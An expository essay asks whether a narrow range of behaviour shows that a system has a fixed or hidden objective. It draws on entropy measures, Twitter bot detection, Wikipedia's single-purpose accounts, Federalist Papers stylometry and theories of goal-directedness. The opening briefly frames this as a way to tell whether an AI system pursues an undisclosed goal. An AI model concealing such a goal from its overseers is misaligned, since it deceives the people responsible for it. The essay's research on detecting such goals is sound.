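# Does a narrow range of behaviour reveal a fixed objective?

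## The question and the measures it uses

A behavioural repertoire is the set of things a system does, weighted by how often it does them. Some repertoires are very small. A thermostat turns a heater on and off, a spam program sends one message to a million addresses, and an animal in a bare cage may pace the same few metres for hours. People often infer that a system which does only one thing must have that thing as its goal. Researchers who look for automated accounts on social networks rely on a version of this inference. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over other versions, the computer scientists because they want to know whether an AI system pursues an undisclosed goal. The question here is how far a measure of the variety in a system's behaviour can serve as evidence that the system pursues a goal, or that it hides one.

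### One account and four claims

An account on Twitter (now X) might post only job vacancies, all in the same format, with an employer, a job title, a town and a link. In *280 Characters to Employment*, Sobol, Tonneau and colleagues (2024) gathered 22 million distinct vacancy tweets that gave an occupation and a place in the United States. The tweets averaged 16.9 words, and 85.61% of them linked to an outside site. One of their examples reads "ADP wants an Associate Client Support Consultant in El Paso". The same sentence could advertise another vacancy with only the employer, title and city changed.

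The account's narrowness might show any of four things:

- that the account is automated, meaning that a program writes or sends the posts;
- that the account has an objective;
- which objective it has;
- that the objective is fixed, and would stay the same next year or in other circumstances.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next. In *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (Clark, Williams and colleagues, 2016), two evaluators read the tweets of 1,000 accounts and classed an account as automated if they saw any sign of an algorithm. The paper's description of "robots" includes help-wanted accounts, along with weather and police-scanner accounts. Job alerts also appear among its samples from "cyborgs", accounts that post borrowed content or combine a program with a human. The study did not code the accounts by purpose. Automation and narrowness also don't always go together.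 A clerk who pastes in vacancies by hand is just as narrow as a program, while a program that posts random lines from novels has a huge vocabulary.

People usually infer a purpose from narrow behaviour without comment. ERE, a trade site for recruiters, listed several Twitter accounts with names like @jobely and said they seemed to exist "for the sole purpose of distributing jobs". That may be true, but an owner might distribute jobs to fill vacancies, to earn a fee on each click, to collect applicants' personal details, or to build up a following and then sell the account. The posts could be identical in all four cases, so an observer can be quite sure that there is a goal and still not know which one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related difficulty, which it calls granularity. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may be after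 that piece, or any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a player who wins a tennis match may have wanted to win it by a margin.

Whether the objective is fixed is a separate question, because it concerns behaviour nobody has yet observed. A year of posts made in a healthy labour market is weak evidence of what the account would do if hiring stopped.

### Policies, objectives and utility functions

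A policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing a system's action in each situation. The job account's policy is roughly "when a new vacancy arrives, put its details into the template and post it". A policy describes what a system does without specifying a goal.

An objective, or goal, is a result (or a ranking of results) that a system's behaviour tends to bring about and that helps explain the behaviour. The job account also tends to raise Twitter's electricity bill slightly, but that rise is not an objective because it doesn't help explain the posts. The definition leaves open where the system ends. If the program cannot respond when vacancies go unfilled, it may have no objective on its own, but the program and its owner together may have one.

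A utility function expresses an objective by assigning a number to each result, with higher numbers for results the system is taken to prefer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that gets +1 if it obtains some cheese and −1 if it does not. Only the comparison between the numbers matters, so +10 and 0 would describe the same preference.

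A fixed objective stays the same across time and circumstances. A hidden objective is one a system pursues that its users or overseers have not been told about. An objective can be either without being the other. For example, a job board may have the fixed objective of filling vacancies and be open about it. An account that poses as a job board so its owner can harvest CVs one month and bank details the next has hidden objectives that change.

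### Entropy and the effective number of options

To call a repertoire narrow in any useful sense, one needs a number. A plain count of distinct items is a poor choice: an account with 9,999 job posts and one birthday greeting would score two topics, the same as an account that splits its posts evenly between jobs and greetings. Entropy takes the frequencies into account. If option *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the behaviour, then

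H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

H is measured in nats when using natural logarithms and in bits when using logarithms to base 2. It is zero when the system always takes the same option. For *n* options, its maximum is ln *n* nats, which it reaches when the system takes all of them equally often.

Suppose 97% of the job account's posts are about vacancies and 3% are career advice. The vacancies contribute −0.97 × ln 0.97, about 0.03, and the advice contributes −0.03 × ln 0.03, about 0.105, so H is about 0.13 nats. An account that spreads its posts evenly over ten topics has an H of ln 10, about 2.30 nats.

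An entropy of 0.13 nats is hard for most people to picture, and the exponential of entropy, exp(H), is easier to read. It is 1.14 for the job account and exactly 10 for the account with ten equal topics. Ecologists use the same quantity to measure the variety of species. The mathematician Tom Leinster, in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), explains it as average rarity, where type *i* has rarity 1/*pᵢ* and the average is a geometric mean weighted by each type's share. He calls exp(H) an "effective number" because it equals *n* when there are *n* equally common types and is barely more than 1 when one type accounts for nearly everything. English has 26 letters, but their entropy in written text is about 4.1 bits, the same as for about 17 equally common letters.

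The exponential of entropy, exp(H), also reflects a shrinking repertoire better than entropy does. If a plague wipes out 90% of a million equally common species, entropy falls by only 17%, whereas exp(H) falls by 90%, as *Entropy and Diversity* points out.

Both numbers depend on what the observer counts as well as on the system. An account that posts job vacancies in ten occupations equally often has one effective topic but ten effective occupations. In *Behavioral Diversity as a Potential Indicator of Positive Animal Welfare*, Miller, Vicino and colleagues (2020) review studies that apply the entropy formula to captive animals, and they advise comparing scores only between animals scored with the same list of behaviours. One cheetah study in their review linked varied behaviour to lower levels of stress-hormone residues, and another linked it to higher levels. The second study may have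 differed because it counted rest as a behaviour.

Logs of AI agents have the same problem. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) ran a study-planning agent in two software frameworks, one with an OpenAI model and one with a Google model. The entropies for actions, tools and sequences of steps were identical because the recording scheme reduced every run to the same five steps.

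Entropy also doesn't measure importance. The 3% of the job account's posts that fall outside its main topic add 0.14 to its effective number of topics, whether they offer career advice or ask applicants for scans of their passports. This is a problem for anyone looking for a hidden objective, because the acts that reveal it may be rare.

### Three places where a repertoire can be narrow

A system can be narrow in the words or actions it produces, in its response to each situation, or in the results it brings about. MacDermott and colleagues use an example that shows the difference. A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse that always heads for the cheese moves left and right equally often, but it responds the same way each time to a given position of the cheese, and it always gets the cheese. A mouse that always turns left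 has the narrowest possible range of movement, but its results vary because it gets the cheese only half the time.

| Mouse | Effective number of moves | Effective number of moves, given where the cheese is | Effective number of results (cheese or no cheese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads for the cheese 80% of the time | 2 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Always turns left | 1 | 1 | 2 |
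| Chooses at random | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An observer who counted only moves would conclude that the left-turning mouse is the single-minded one. That might be right if its objective were to reach the left end of the corridor, since it also ends up in the same place every time. The results column therefore has the same weakness as any other count, because the observer has to decide which results to record, and that decision already includes a guess about the objective.

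Researchers who study decision-making measure the link between situation and action by the mutual information between the two, which is the entropy of a system's actions overall minus their average entropy once the situation is known. Wu and Sims (2026) call this measure policy complexity in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*. A low value means that behaviour hardly depends on the situation. The cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69 nats, the most that two equally likely positions allow. The left-turning mouse and the random mouse both score zero, so a low value can mean either rigid repetition or noise.

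Arigbabu scores an AI agent's actions, sequences of steps and outcomes separately, and considers moderate variety in the sequences with little variety in the outcomes a common desirable pattern. According to Arigbabu, low action entropy (little variety in the actions) could mean either procedural focus or excessive rigidity, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### When narrowness counts as evidence

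Narrowness supports the claim that a system has an objective only as far as narrowness is more probable with an objective than without one. Philosophers know the general principle as the law of likelihood. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival if and only if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

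P(narrow behaviour | objective) / P(narrow behaviour | no objective)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of systems with an objective behave narrowly and 25% of systems without one do. The ratio of these probabilities is 2. It would also be 2 if the figures were 5% and 2.5%, because only their relative size matters. If the figures were equal, the ratio would be 1, and narrow behaviour would be no evidence of an objective. A ratio of 2 is weak evidence. If one system in ten has an objective, seeing narrow behaviour moves the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

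The numerator of the ratio depends on how the possible objectives are weighted, because "It has an objective" covers a separate hypothesis for each one, and some objectives call for monotonous behaviour while others call for variety. If half the objectives under consideration produce narrow behaviour 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the numerator is the 50% used above. If only a tenth are of the monotonous sort, the numerator falls to 18% and the ratio to 0.72, so narrowness counts slightly against an objective. Strict likelihoodists, a school of statisticians and philosophers described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would refuse to compute such a ratio because it depends on these weights. Less strict observers can compute it, but they should explain their weights. They also need a separate ratio for each of the four claims, since a template sentence may be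 strong evidence of a program but weak evidence that the program has a purpose.

The denominator of the ratio depends on what else makes behaviour narrow. One cause is limited ability. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) cites evidence that people facing an open-ended choice think of only a few options, mostly ones that work well in general. Its model predicts that a decision-maker with little spare capacity will rely on whatever it does most often elsewhere. A monotonous environment can also narrow behaviour. Miller and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, and in 78.6% of them richer surroundings were associated with more varied behaviour. An assigned job narrows behaviour too, as with a program whose only function is to post vacancies. So does habit, which in captive animals can develop into stereotypy, described in *Investigating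 Unused Tools for the Animal Behavioral Diversity Toolkit* as repetitive and functionless. Training can leave a language model with a few stock ways of answering.

None of these causes rules out an objective. Wu and Sims trained simulated agents to cross a grid of hazards for the same reward, but varied the penalty for using information about their current position. Heavier penalties produced simpler policies that collected less reward. Since the goal stayed the same, the penalty explains the differences in how closely the agents fitted their moves to their position.

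There are four views on whether narrow behaviour is evidence of a fixed objective. One, familiar from bot detection and stylometry (the statistical study of writing style), is that a small vocabulary and a small range of topics reveal a single purpose. Another, from the philosophy and psychology of purpose, is that a sign of a fixed goal is that a system reaches consistent results by varied means. Researchers who build formal scores of goal-directedness, the degree to which an objective explains behaviour, ask whether a goal predicts what the system does better than a plain rule or chance would. Sceptics who work on inferring goals from behaviour argue that too many objectives fit the same behaviour for behaviour alone to identify one.

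## The case that a narrow vocabulary and topic range expose a single purpose

An ordinary Twitter user writes about whatever comes up, such as lunch, a late bus or a football result. A program built to announce vacancies posts only about vacancies, and its owner gains nothing by giving it more words than the announcements need. People who look for automated accounts therefore treat a small vocabulary and a single topic as signs that an account was built for one job, and they take that job to be its purpose.

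The argument is appealing partly because variety is hard to fake. In their study of 1,000 hand-coded accounts, Clark and colleagues used only text because spam programs could imitate other signs of a human owner, such as the daily rhythm of posting. They argued that even an account that copies other people's writing cannot fully match the rate at which people introduce new words in their posts.

### Three measurements of a Twitter account

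Clark and colleagues calculated three numbers for each of the 1,000 most active accounts in a sample of tweets with location data from April to July 2014.

The first is how much an account's tweets differ from one another. For two tweets *t₁* and *t₂*, the researchers found the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both tweets in the same order, gaps allowed. The dissimilarity of the pair is the share of all their characters that falls outside it:

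D(*t₁*, *t₂*) = (|*t₁*| + |*t₂*| − 2 × |LCS|) / (|*t₁*| + |*t₂*|)

Here |*t*| is the number of characters, including spaces. The paper's example is the pair "I love Twitter" and "I love to spam". Each has 14 characters, and their longest common subsequence, "I love t", has 8, so D = (14 + 14 − 16) / 28 = 3/7, or about 0.43. Two invented vacancies, "Nurse wanted in Tulsa" and "Nurse wanted in Omaha", have 21 characters each and a longest common subsequence of 17, so D = 8/42, or about 0.19. An account's score is the average of D over every pair of its tweets.

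The second number, γ, measures how quickly an account runs out of new words. Almost every word in the first few tweets is new, but after a thousand words most have already appeared. The researchers calculated the average gap, in words, between the first appearance of the *n*th distinct word and that of the next one, as if the text had been shuffled many times. The rate of new words is one divided by that gap. It falls roughly as *n* to the power −γ, so a higher γ means the account runs out of new words faster.

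The third number is simply links per tweet, since spammers usually want readers to go somewhere else.

Clark and colleagues classed an account as automated if any of its three scores was too many standard deviations from the average for human accounts. With 400 tweets per account, this rule correctly classified 90.32% of automated accounts and 95.21% of human ones. It therefore flagged automated accounts about 19 times as often as human ones, a likelihood ratio that makes a flag strong evidence of automation.

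They had set the cut-offs using the same 1,000 accounts, so a second collection gave a fairer test. There the rule caught 86% of the automated accounts but also flagged 22% of the supposedly human ones. Much of the error came from the labels. The collection counted accounts as human if Twitter had not suspended them, so it could include bots that Twitter permits, such as weather bots and help-wanted bots. When the researchers coded 1,000 of these accounts by hand, accuracy rose from 84% to 96%.

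The rule flags accounts that depart from the human average in either direction. Human accounts clustered tightly on all three measures while automated accounts varied widely, so an account could be flagged for being too varied as well as too narrow. The 90.32% therefore measures how well the rule recognises automated accounts by their difference from people, not how many of them stood out by being narrow.

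### Groups of accounts that act alike

An account can also have a narrow range of actions, whatever words it uses. In *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016) introduced digital DNA, a method that assigns a letter to each kind of action. In the version they later used, A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet (a repost of someone else's tweet). An account's history becomes a string such as AAACATCAAC, up to 3,200 letters long.

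Their main case was a group of almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for one candidate in the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. The accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers. They posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations from well-known people, but whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. A second group of 464 automated accounts mixed adverts for products on Amazon with harmless tweets. Neither group had an obviously narrow range of topics, and an existing classifier that examined accounts one at a time caught only 169 of the 991 retweeters.

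Cresci and colleagues compared the accounts with each other instead. They looked for the longest common substring, which, unlike the subsequence in the Twitter text study, allows no gaps. The longest common substring of WASHINGTON and RINGTONE, for example, is INGTON. For every group size *k*, they found the longest run of actions that at least *k* accounts shared. This length falls sharply among human accounts as *k* grows, but 400 of the retweeters shared a run of 774 actions.

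In a mixture of automated and human accounts, the shared run stays long as *k* rises, until the group can grow only by taking in human accounts. Then it drops steeply. The method places its dividing line at the steepest drop and needs no labelled examples. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *Social Fingerprinting*, reported these results:

| Mixture | Automated accounts found | Human accounts wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
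|---|---|---|---|
| Retweeters of the candidate and human accounts | 963 of 991 | 18 of 942 | 97.6% |
| Amazon advertisers and human accounts | 398 of 464 | 0 of 468 | 92.9% |

When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the dividing line, accuracy for the Amazon mixture rose to 97.0%.

A spammer who knew about the method might try to evade it by shuffling the order of an account's actions. Cresci and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 random reorderings of each automated account's string. The shared runs became shorter, but the automated groups still looked very different from the human one. Their entropy was lower because one kind of action tended to predominate in each account, while human accounts divided their actions almost evenly. This directly supports the idea that a narrow repertoire identifies a bot, and it doesn't depend on vocabulary.

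*Social Fingerprinting* argues that accounts that belong to one owner and carry out one illicit activity "must necessarily have the same goal, and hence similar behaviors". This infers behaviour from a goal, but a detector has to start from behaviour. For that step, Cresci and colleagues claim less, treating similarity only as a proxy for automation. They already knew what the accounts were for because they had seen whom the accounts retweeted and what they advertised. The letter T marks a retweet without identifying whom the account retweeted.

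In their 2016 study, Cresci and colleagues also tried an alphabet based on content, with different letters for tweets containing links, hashtags, mentions, pictures or video, a combination of these, or plain text. This alphabet showed no significant difference between the Amazon accounts and human accounts, even though the Amazon accounts existed to post links. The alphabet of tweets, replies and retweets separated the two groups almost perfectly. The accounts seem to have been detectable because they shared the pattern of a program, which would look the same whatever the program was advertising.

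### Wikipedia's single-purpose accounts

Volunteer editors on Wikipedia infer an agenda without software, from the narrow range of topics an account edits. Wikipedia's essay on single-purpose accounts defines them as accounts that edit only one very narrow area or set of articles, or whose edits to many articles seem to serve a common purpose. In group decisions, such as whether to delete an article, other editors may mark such an account with a note that it "has made few or no other edits outside this topic". The note is meant to help counter concealed campaigns, in which people create accounts to fill a vote or simulate public support.

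Experience on Wikipedia gives the inference some support. According to the site's essay on single-purpose accounts, many editors with such accounts turn out to be well-meaning people with a niche interest, but a significant number appear to be promoting something or pushing a point of view. The essay also cites a ruling in which Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes between editors, warned editors with these accounts to avoid giving the impression that their focus on one topic is non-neutral.

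Most of the advice, though, is about when *not* to draw the conclusion. The essay is the opinion of some contributors and not official policy, and it tells editors to consider:

- **How broad the topic is.** "Spiders" and "geometry" count as diverse subjects in themselves. Someone who edits only the page on *Latrodectus*, the genus that includes the black widow, might qualify for the label, but someone who edits only pages about spiders does not. An outsider may also mistake a broad academic field for a narrow one.
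- **The whole history.** An established editor with a varied record can spend a long time on one subject without earning the label.
- **The number of edits.** Five or ten edits on one topic don't necessarily make a single-purpose account, and what the edits contain matters more than how many there are.
- **Motives.** Editors should avoid statements about motives in almost all circumstances.

The first item is the granularity problem again. The last item is why the note mentions only a lack of other edits. The note describes the account's range but does not settle its purpose.

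Volunteers can use range to decide where to look, but they then have to read the edits. The essay treats signs of promotion, advocacy or non-neutral writing as a concern, and careful and cooperative work in a niche as "perfectly acceptable". A zoologist who corrects the *Latrodectus* page and a pest-control firm that fills it with advertising have the same topic range. The second half of the definition also covers people whose range is wide, such as someone whose only purpose is to add links to the same shop in articles on camping, cookery and gardening.

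### What measures of vocabulary tell

Bot hunters took some of their tools from stylometry. The simplest is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) uses the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has five distinct words out of seven, a ratio of about 0.71.

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because later words are more likely to repeat earlier ones. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) relates this fall to Heaps' law, which says that the number of distinct words grows as *L* to the power β, where *L* is the text's length and β is below 1. The ratio then shrinks as *L* to the power β − 1. If β were 0.5, a text 100 times as long would have a tenth of the ratio. A busy account may therefore appear to have a narrower vocabulary than a quiet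 one just because it posts more.

Vocabulary counts from texts of different lengths can still be compared safely when the longer text has fewer distinct words. In the first presidential debate of 2016, Donald Trump spoke 8,402 words to Hillary Clinton's 6,328 but used fewer distinct words, 1,273 to her 1,398. In less clear cases, one could draw a random sample of words from the longer text to match the length of the shorter one. Labbé and colleagues show that this overstates the longer text's vocabulary, by more than 10% at some points in their example, because words cluster by topic. Names of countries, for instance, come up when the discussion turns to foreign policy.

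Labbé and colleagues' model separates a general vocabulary, used whatever the subject, from a specialised one that grows steadily as new subjects come up. With it, they estimate that Trump would have used 1,062 distinct words in his first debate of 2024 if he had spoken only as much as Joe Biden, who used 1,193. Both men were presumably trying to win the same election, and they faced the same audience and questions. We can therefore learn something about how they spoke from the difference in vocabulary, but very little about their goals. Labbé and colleagues point out that a speaker may repeat words deliberately to drive home an argument. A rival with the same goal may prefer detail and variety.

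The statistician Udny Yule proposed a measure in 1944 that depends much less on length. If *N* is the number of words in a text and *S* is the sum of the squared counts of each distinct word, then

K = 10,000 × (*S* − *N*) / *N*²

A text of ten different words has an *S* of 10 and a K of 0, while a text that repeats one word ten times has an *S* of 100 and a K of 9,000. K divided by 10,000 is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same, so a high K means a repetitive text.

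Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara (2015) show in *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts* that K is essentially equivalent to second-order Rényi entropy, a form of entropy that gives less weight to rare items. K therefore changes little as a text gets longer, since the extra length mainly adds rare words. In books by single authors, it was almost constant from about 10,000 words, which would be some 600 tweets of average length from an account posting job vacancies.

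Yule hoped that K would identify authors, but Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara found that it cannot, so it is unlikely to reveal an author's purpose. K did tend to separate human languages from programming languages, which are more repetitive. This fits the Twitter results, where measures of repetition can separate templated text from text that people write freely.

### How the Federalist study identified an author

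Stylometry can identify authors, but the successful methods don't rely on vocabulary size. The best-known example is the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had claims to the same 12 essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine which of the two men wrote them.

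Hamilton and Madison wrote in very similar styles. In the Federalist papers of known authorship, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Topic words didn't help tell them apart either, because the rate of a word like "war" depends on whether the essay is about armies or voting. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual" and considered them dangerous. They preferred function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that a writer needs on any subject.

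The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a 2,000-word paper would have about a 0.25% chance of not containing "upon" if Hamilton wrote it and about a 72% chance if Madison did. The word's absence is thus nearly 300 times as probable if Madison wrote the paper, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Mosteller and Wallace also got smaller odds from a more cautious model, in which a writer's habits vary from one paper to the next.

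They combined the evidence from 30 words, most of which made only a modest difference alone. Under the cautious model, the method assigned all 98 papers of known authorship to the right man. It favoured Madison for all 12 disputed papers. The least certain result, for No. 55, was still 80 to 1 after they scaled down the odds to allow for weaknesses in their assumptions.

Later work mostly agrees. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, tried representations of the text from several large language models, but a small statistical model trained on function words performed best, and it also pointed to Madison. Some papers differ. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) sorted the essays into groups by 70 function words, without using any information about who wrote them, and placed Nos. 55 and 62 in a group with 43 of Hamilton's essays. *Detecting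 multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions* (2011) says function words had been of some use, "albeit limited", in earlier authorship disputes.

Mosteller and Wallace removed "law", "executive", "war" and other words that might vary with the subject, which are the words that would show a reader what an essay was arguing for. The remaining words identify a writer because their use stays much the same whatever the writer is trying to do. Their method distinguished Hamilton from Madison even though both men had the same declared aim in these essays.

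The case also shows that an unchanging style is poor evidence of a fixed objective. The two men were slow to claim their essays, probably because some of the arguments contradicted political positions they took later. Yet their styles were stable enough for the method to work on writings spread over a quarter of a century.

### From automation to purpose

The Twitter study allows a more direct test because it included several kinds of automated accounts. Clark and colleagues sorted the accounts by how they produced their text, but the descriptions and sample tweets also give some idea of what the accounts were for.

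| Kind of account | How it produces text | Vocabulary | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Fills in a fixed template | Strictly limited | To give updates on weather, police calls or vacancies |
| Cyborg | Borrows text or uses loose, generic messages | Much larger than a robot's | Often to promote a product or an idea while passing as a person |
| Human spammer | A person uses a program to post bursts of near-identical tweets | Like other people's outside the bursts | To win followers or attention |

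The smallest vocabularies belonged to weather stations and police scanners, whose purpose anyone can see. The covert promoters had larger ones because they borrowed words to look human. The line between the kinds is blurred, as the job adverts among the cyborg samples show, and the study gives no separate vocabulary score for each kind. Even so, the order it describes is the reverse of what we would expect if a small vocabulary exposed hidden purposes.

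Human spammers raise a different difficulty, because their purpose may be obvious only in a burst of repetitive tweets. Some of the sample tweets beg a pop star to follow the sender, over and over, with only a number changed at the end. Clark and colleagues note that their method will miss such an account if the sampled tweets don't include the burst, because the rest of its writing looks human. They also found "quoters", accounts dedicated to passages from literature or song lyrics, which they classed as human. A quoter may have as narrow a purpose as a job bot, but its vocabulary comes from all the texts it quotes.

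The human evaluators also had trouble telling the kinds apart. They disagreed on fewer than 1% of the accounts finally classified as human, but on about 60% of those classified as robots, nearly always because one of them had chosen "cyborg". For the hardest cases, they found out what an account was for by reading the name and description its owner had written, which helped especially with promotional accounts and news sources.

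A broad vocabulary doesn't rule out automation either. In *Lexical Analysis of Automated Accounts on Twitter*, Inuwa-Dutse, Bello and Korkontzelos (2018) classified accounts by type-token ratio, contractions, emoticons and lexical diversity, which they define as the share of a tweet left after removing links, user names and very common words. They reached 86% accuracy on 200 carefully collected accounts, but only about 65% on two older collections. Among accounts with many followers, the automated ones scored higher on lexical diversity than the human ones. The researchers suggest that these automated accounts, which include broadcasters such as the BBC, keep large audiences informed on many topics. The reliability of these tests depends on how often such exceptions occur and how newer bots write.

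Researchers add a different kind of evidence when they want to know an account's purpose. *Vaporous Marketing* (Clark, Jones and colleagues, 2018) applied the three measures from the 2016 study to accounts that had tweeted about electronic cigarettes. In a hand-coded sample of 1,000 accounts, the measures caught 94.6% of the automated accounts and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the human ones. But to decide which tweets were commercial, the researchers searched for words such as "buy", "coupon", "discount" and "free". Two people then checked a random sample of 500 tweets from the commercial category and judged 88.4% relevant to it.

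The researchers even used purpose as evidence of automation. They classed any tweet with at least three pieces of advertising jargon as automated, without measuring how varied the account's writing was. The three measures need only a count of the links in each tweet, but to find commercial tweets the researchers also read the web addresses, and they counted a tweet as an advertisement if an address contained at least three marketing words.

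## The case that a fixed goal shows in steady results reached by varied means

Bot hunters and stylometrists look for sameness in a system's output. An older tradition looks for steady results and expects the actions that produce them to vary. If a job-posting program loses its feed of vacancies, it stops posting. A recruiter who loses the same feed may phone employers or search the newspapers instead. On the older view, her changes of method are the evidence that she has a goal, even though any count of actions would show that she has a broader repertoire than the program.

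### Romeo and the iron filings

William James (1890) gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The Principles of Psychology*, where he compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both go straight to their target if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for ever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, and the path can change indefinitely.

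James also compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If a jar full of water is turned upside down over the pail, they lodge beneath its base and stay there. A frog in the same position also swims straight up and hits the glass, but then it explores, goes back down and escapes round the rim.

The members of each pair behave alike until an obstacle appears. Romeo and the filings both travel in a straight line, so that path is about as probable with a goal as without one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A detour around the wall is much more probable if Romeo is after Juliet than if something is merely pulling him in her direction. An observer would therefore learn more from a single blocked journey than from years of records of unobstructed ones.

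James treated the pursuit of ends and the choice of means as the mark of a mind. This claims more than that a system has an objective, and some of his own examples are hard to reconcile with it. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery could not do this, since pulling the trigger of an empty gun barrel does not fire the barrel next to it. James reported the argument without endorsing it. He also noted that the frogs' wiping movements vary so little that they resemble a jumping-jack's, and that sometimes the stump just moves through the air. The frog's behaviour is thus stereotyped as long as its usual method works, and a record of that period would not show whether it had another method.

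### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

Half a century later, engineers had machines that behaved more like Romeo than like the filings. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, connected such machines to purposeful behaviour. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

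Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the system stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movements, though extremely regular and designed for a purpose, are not directed at any final condition.

A homing torpedo steers by negative feedback. It senses how far it is off course, turns to reduce the error, and repeats. If the target swerves, the torpedo makes different turns and still closes in. Because the turns depend on the error, predicting them requires knowing where the target is.

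Some acts happen without feedback. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement by sight, but this doesn't show that the snake had no goal. Feedback can also go wrong. A machine following a moving light can overshoot by more each time until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients try to drink a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They plainly have a goal, even though their results are unsteady.

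Philosophers then tried to say what such systems have in common without mentioning goals in the definition. R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 emphasised the variety of routes to an outcome, and Ernest Nagel, from 1961, added conditions on how the system is organised. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises the two properties that came out of this work:

- **Plasticity:** the system reaches a given outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
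- **Persistence:** if something disturbs the system, within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated.

A falcon makes for its prey from any corner of a field, and it shows persistence by changing its flight when the prey moves. The knee-jerk reflex does not show persistence, as Nagel pointed out in lectures reviewed in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012). The biologist Ernst Mayr had explained goal-directed processes as those that a program controls. Nagel replied that a reflex may have a program in that sense and still not be goal-directed. The same objection applies to a bot that posts job listings from a template. The template explains why the posts are alike, but a bot that keeps filling it in after every link has broken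 isn't compensating for the failure.

Tugby also reports a later example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a weapon steers itself towards innocent people, contrary to the designer's intentions. On this approach the weapon's goal is whatever it steers towards, even if the designer intended something else, so a system could have an objective that nobody knew about.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both properties into numbers. Their score for persistence is

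P = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves a system makes, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the share that would do so by chance. A system that moves at random scores 0 on average, and one that always approaches the goal scores 1. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and take 1 divided by the slope of the best-fitting line. If starting a millimetre further away adds a millimetre to the path, plasticity is 1. If it adds five, plasticity is 0.2.

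They applied the persistence score to *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant at one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, tumble into a random new direction and swim again, with longer runs when the concentration is rising. The score was around 0.04 along most of the channel. With *R* at 0.5, that means about 52 of every 100 half-second moves went towards the attractant. Measured by entropy, the bacterium's choice of direction is almost as varied as possible, with an effective number of 1.998 out of 2. Its bias towards the attractant is still real, but it shows only when someone scores the moves against the right goal. A bacterium that always swam straight away from the attractant would be perfectly repetitive but would have no persistence towards it.

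A system can score high on persistence and low on plasticity, or the reverse. Lee and McShea illustrate the first case with a person who zigzags, nearly always getting slightly closer to the goal but by a very long path, and the second with a person who mostly dithers but makes rare, direct dashes towards it. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and may be more than one thing. They also say that their scores cannot decide whether a system is goal-directed, and whoever uses the scores has to choose the goal first.

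### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back after a push. It is both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel accepted that without some further condition, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the concept would be useless.

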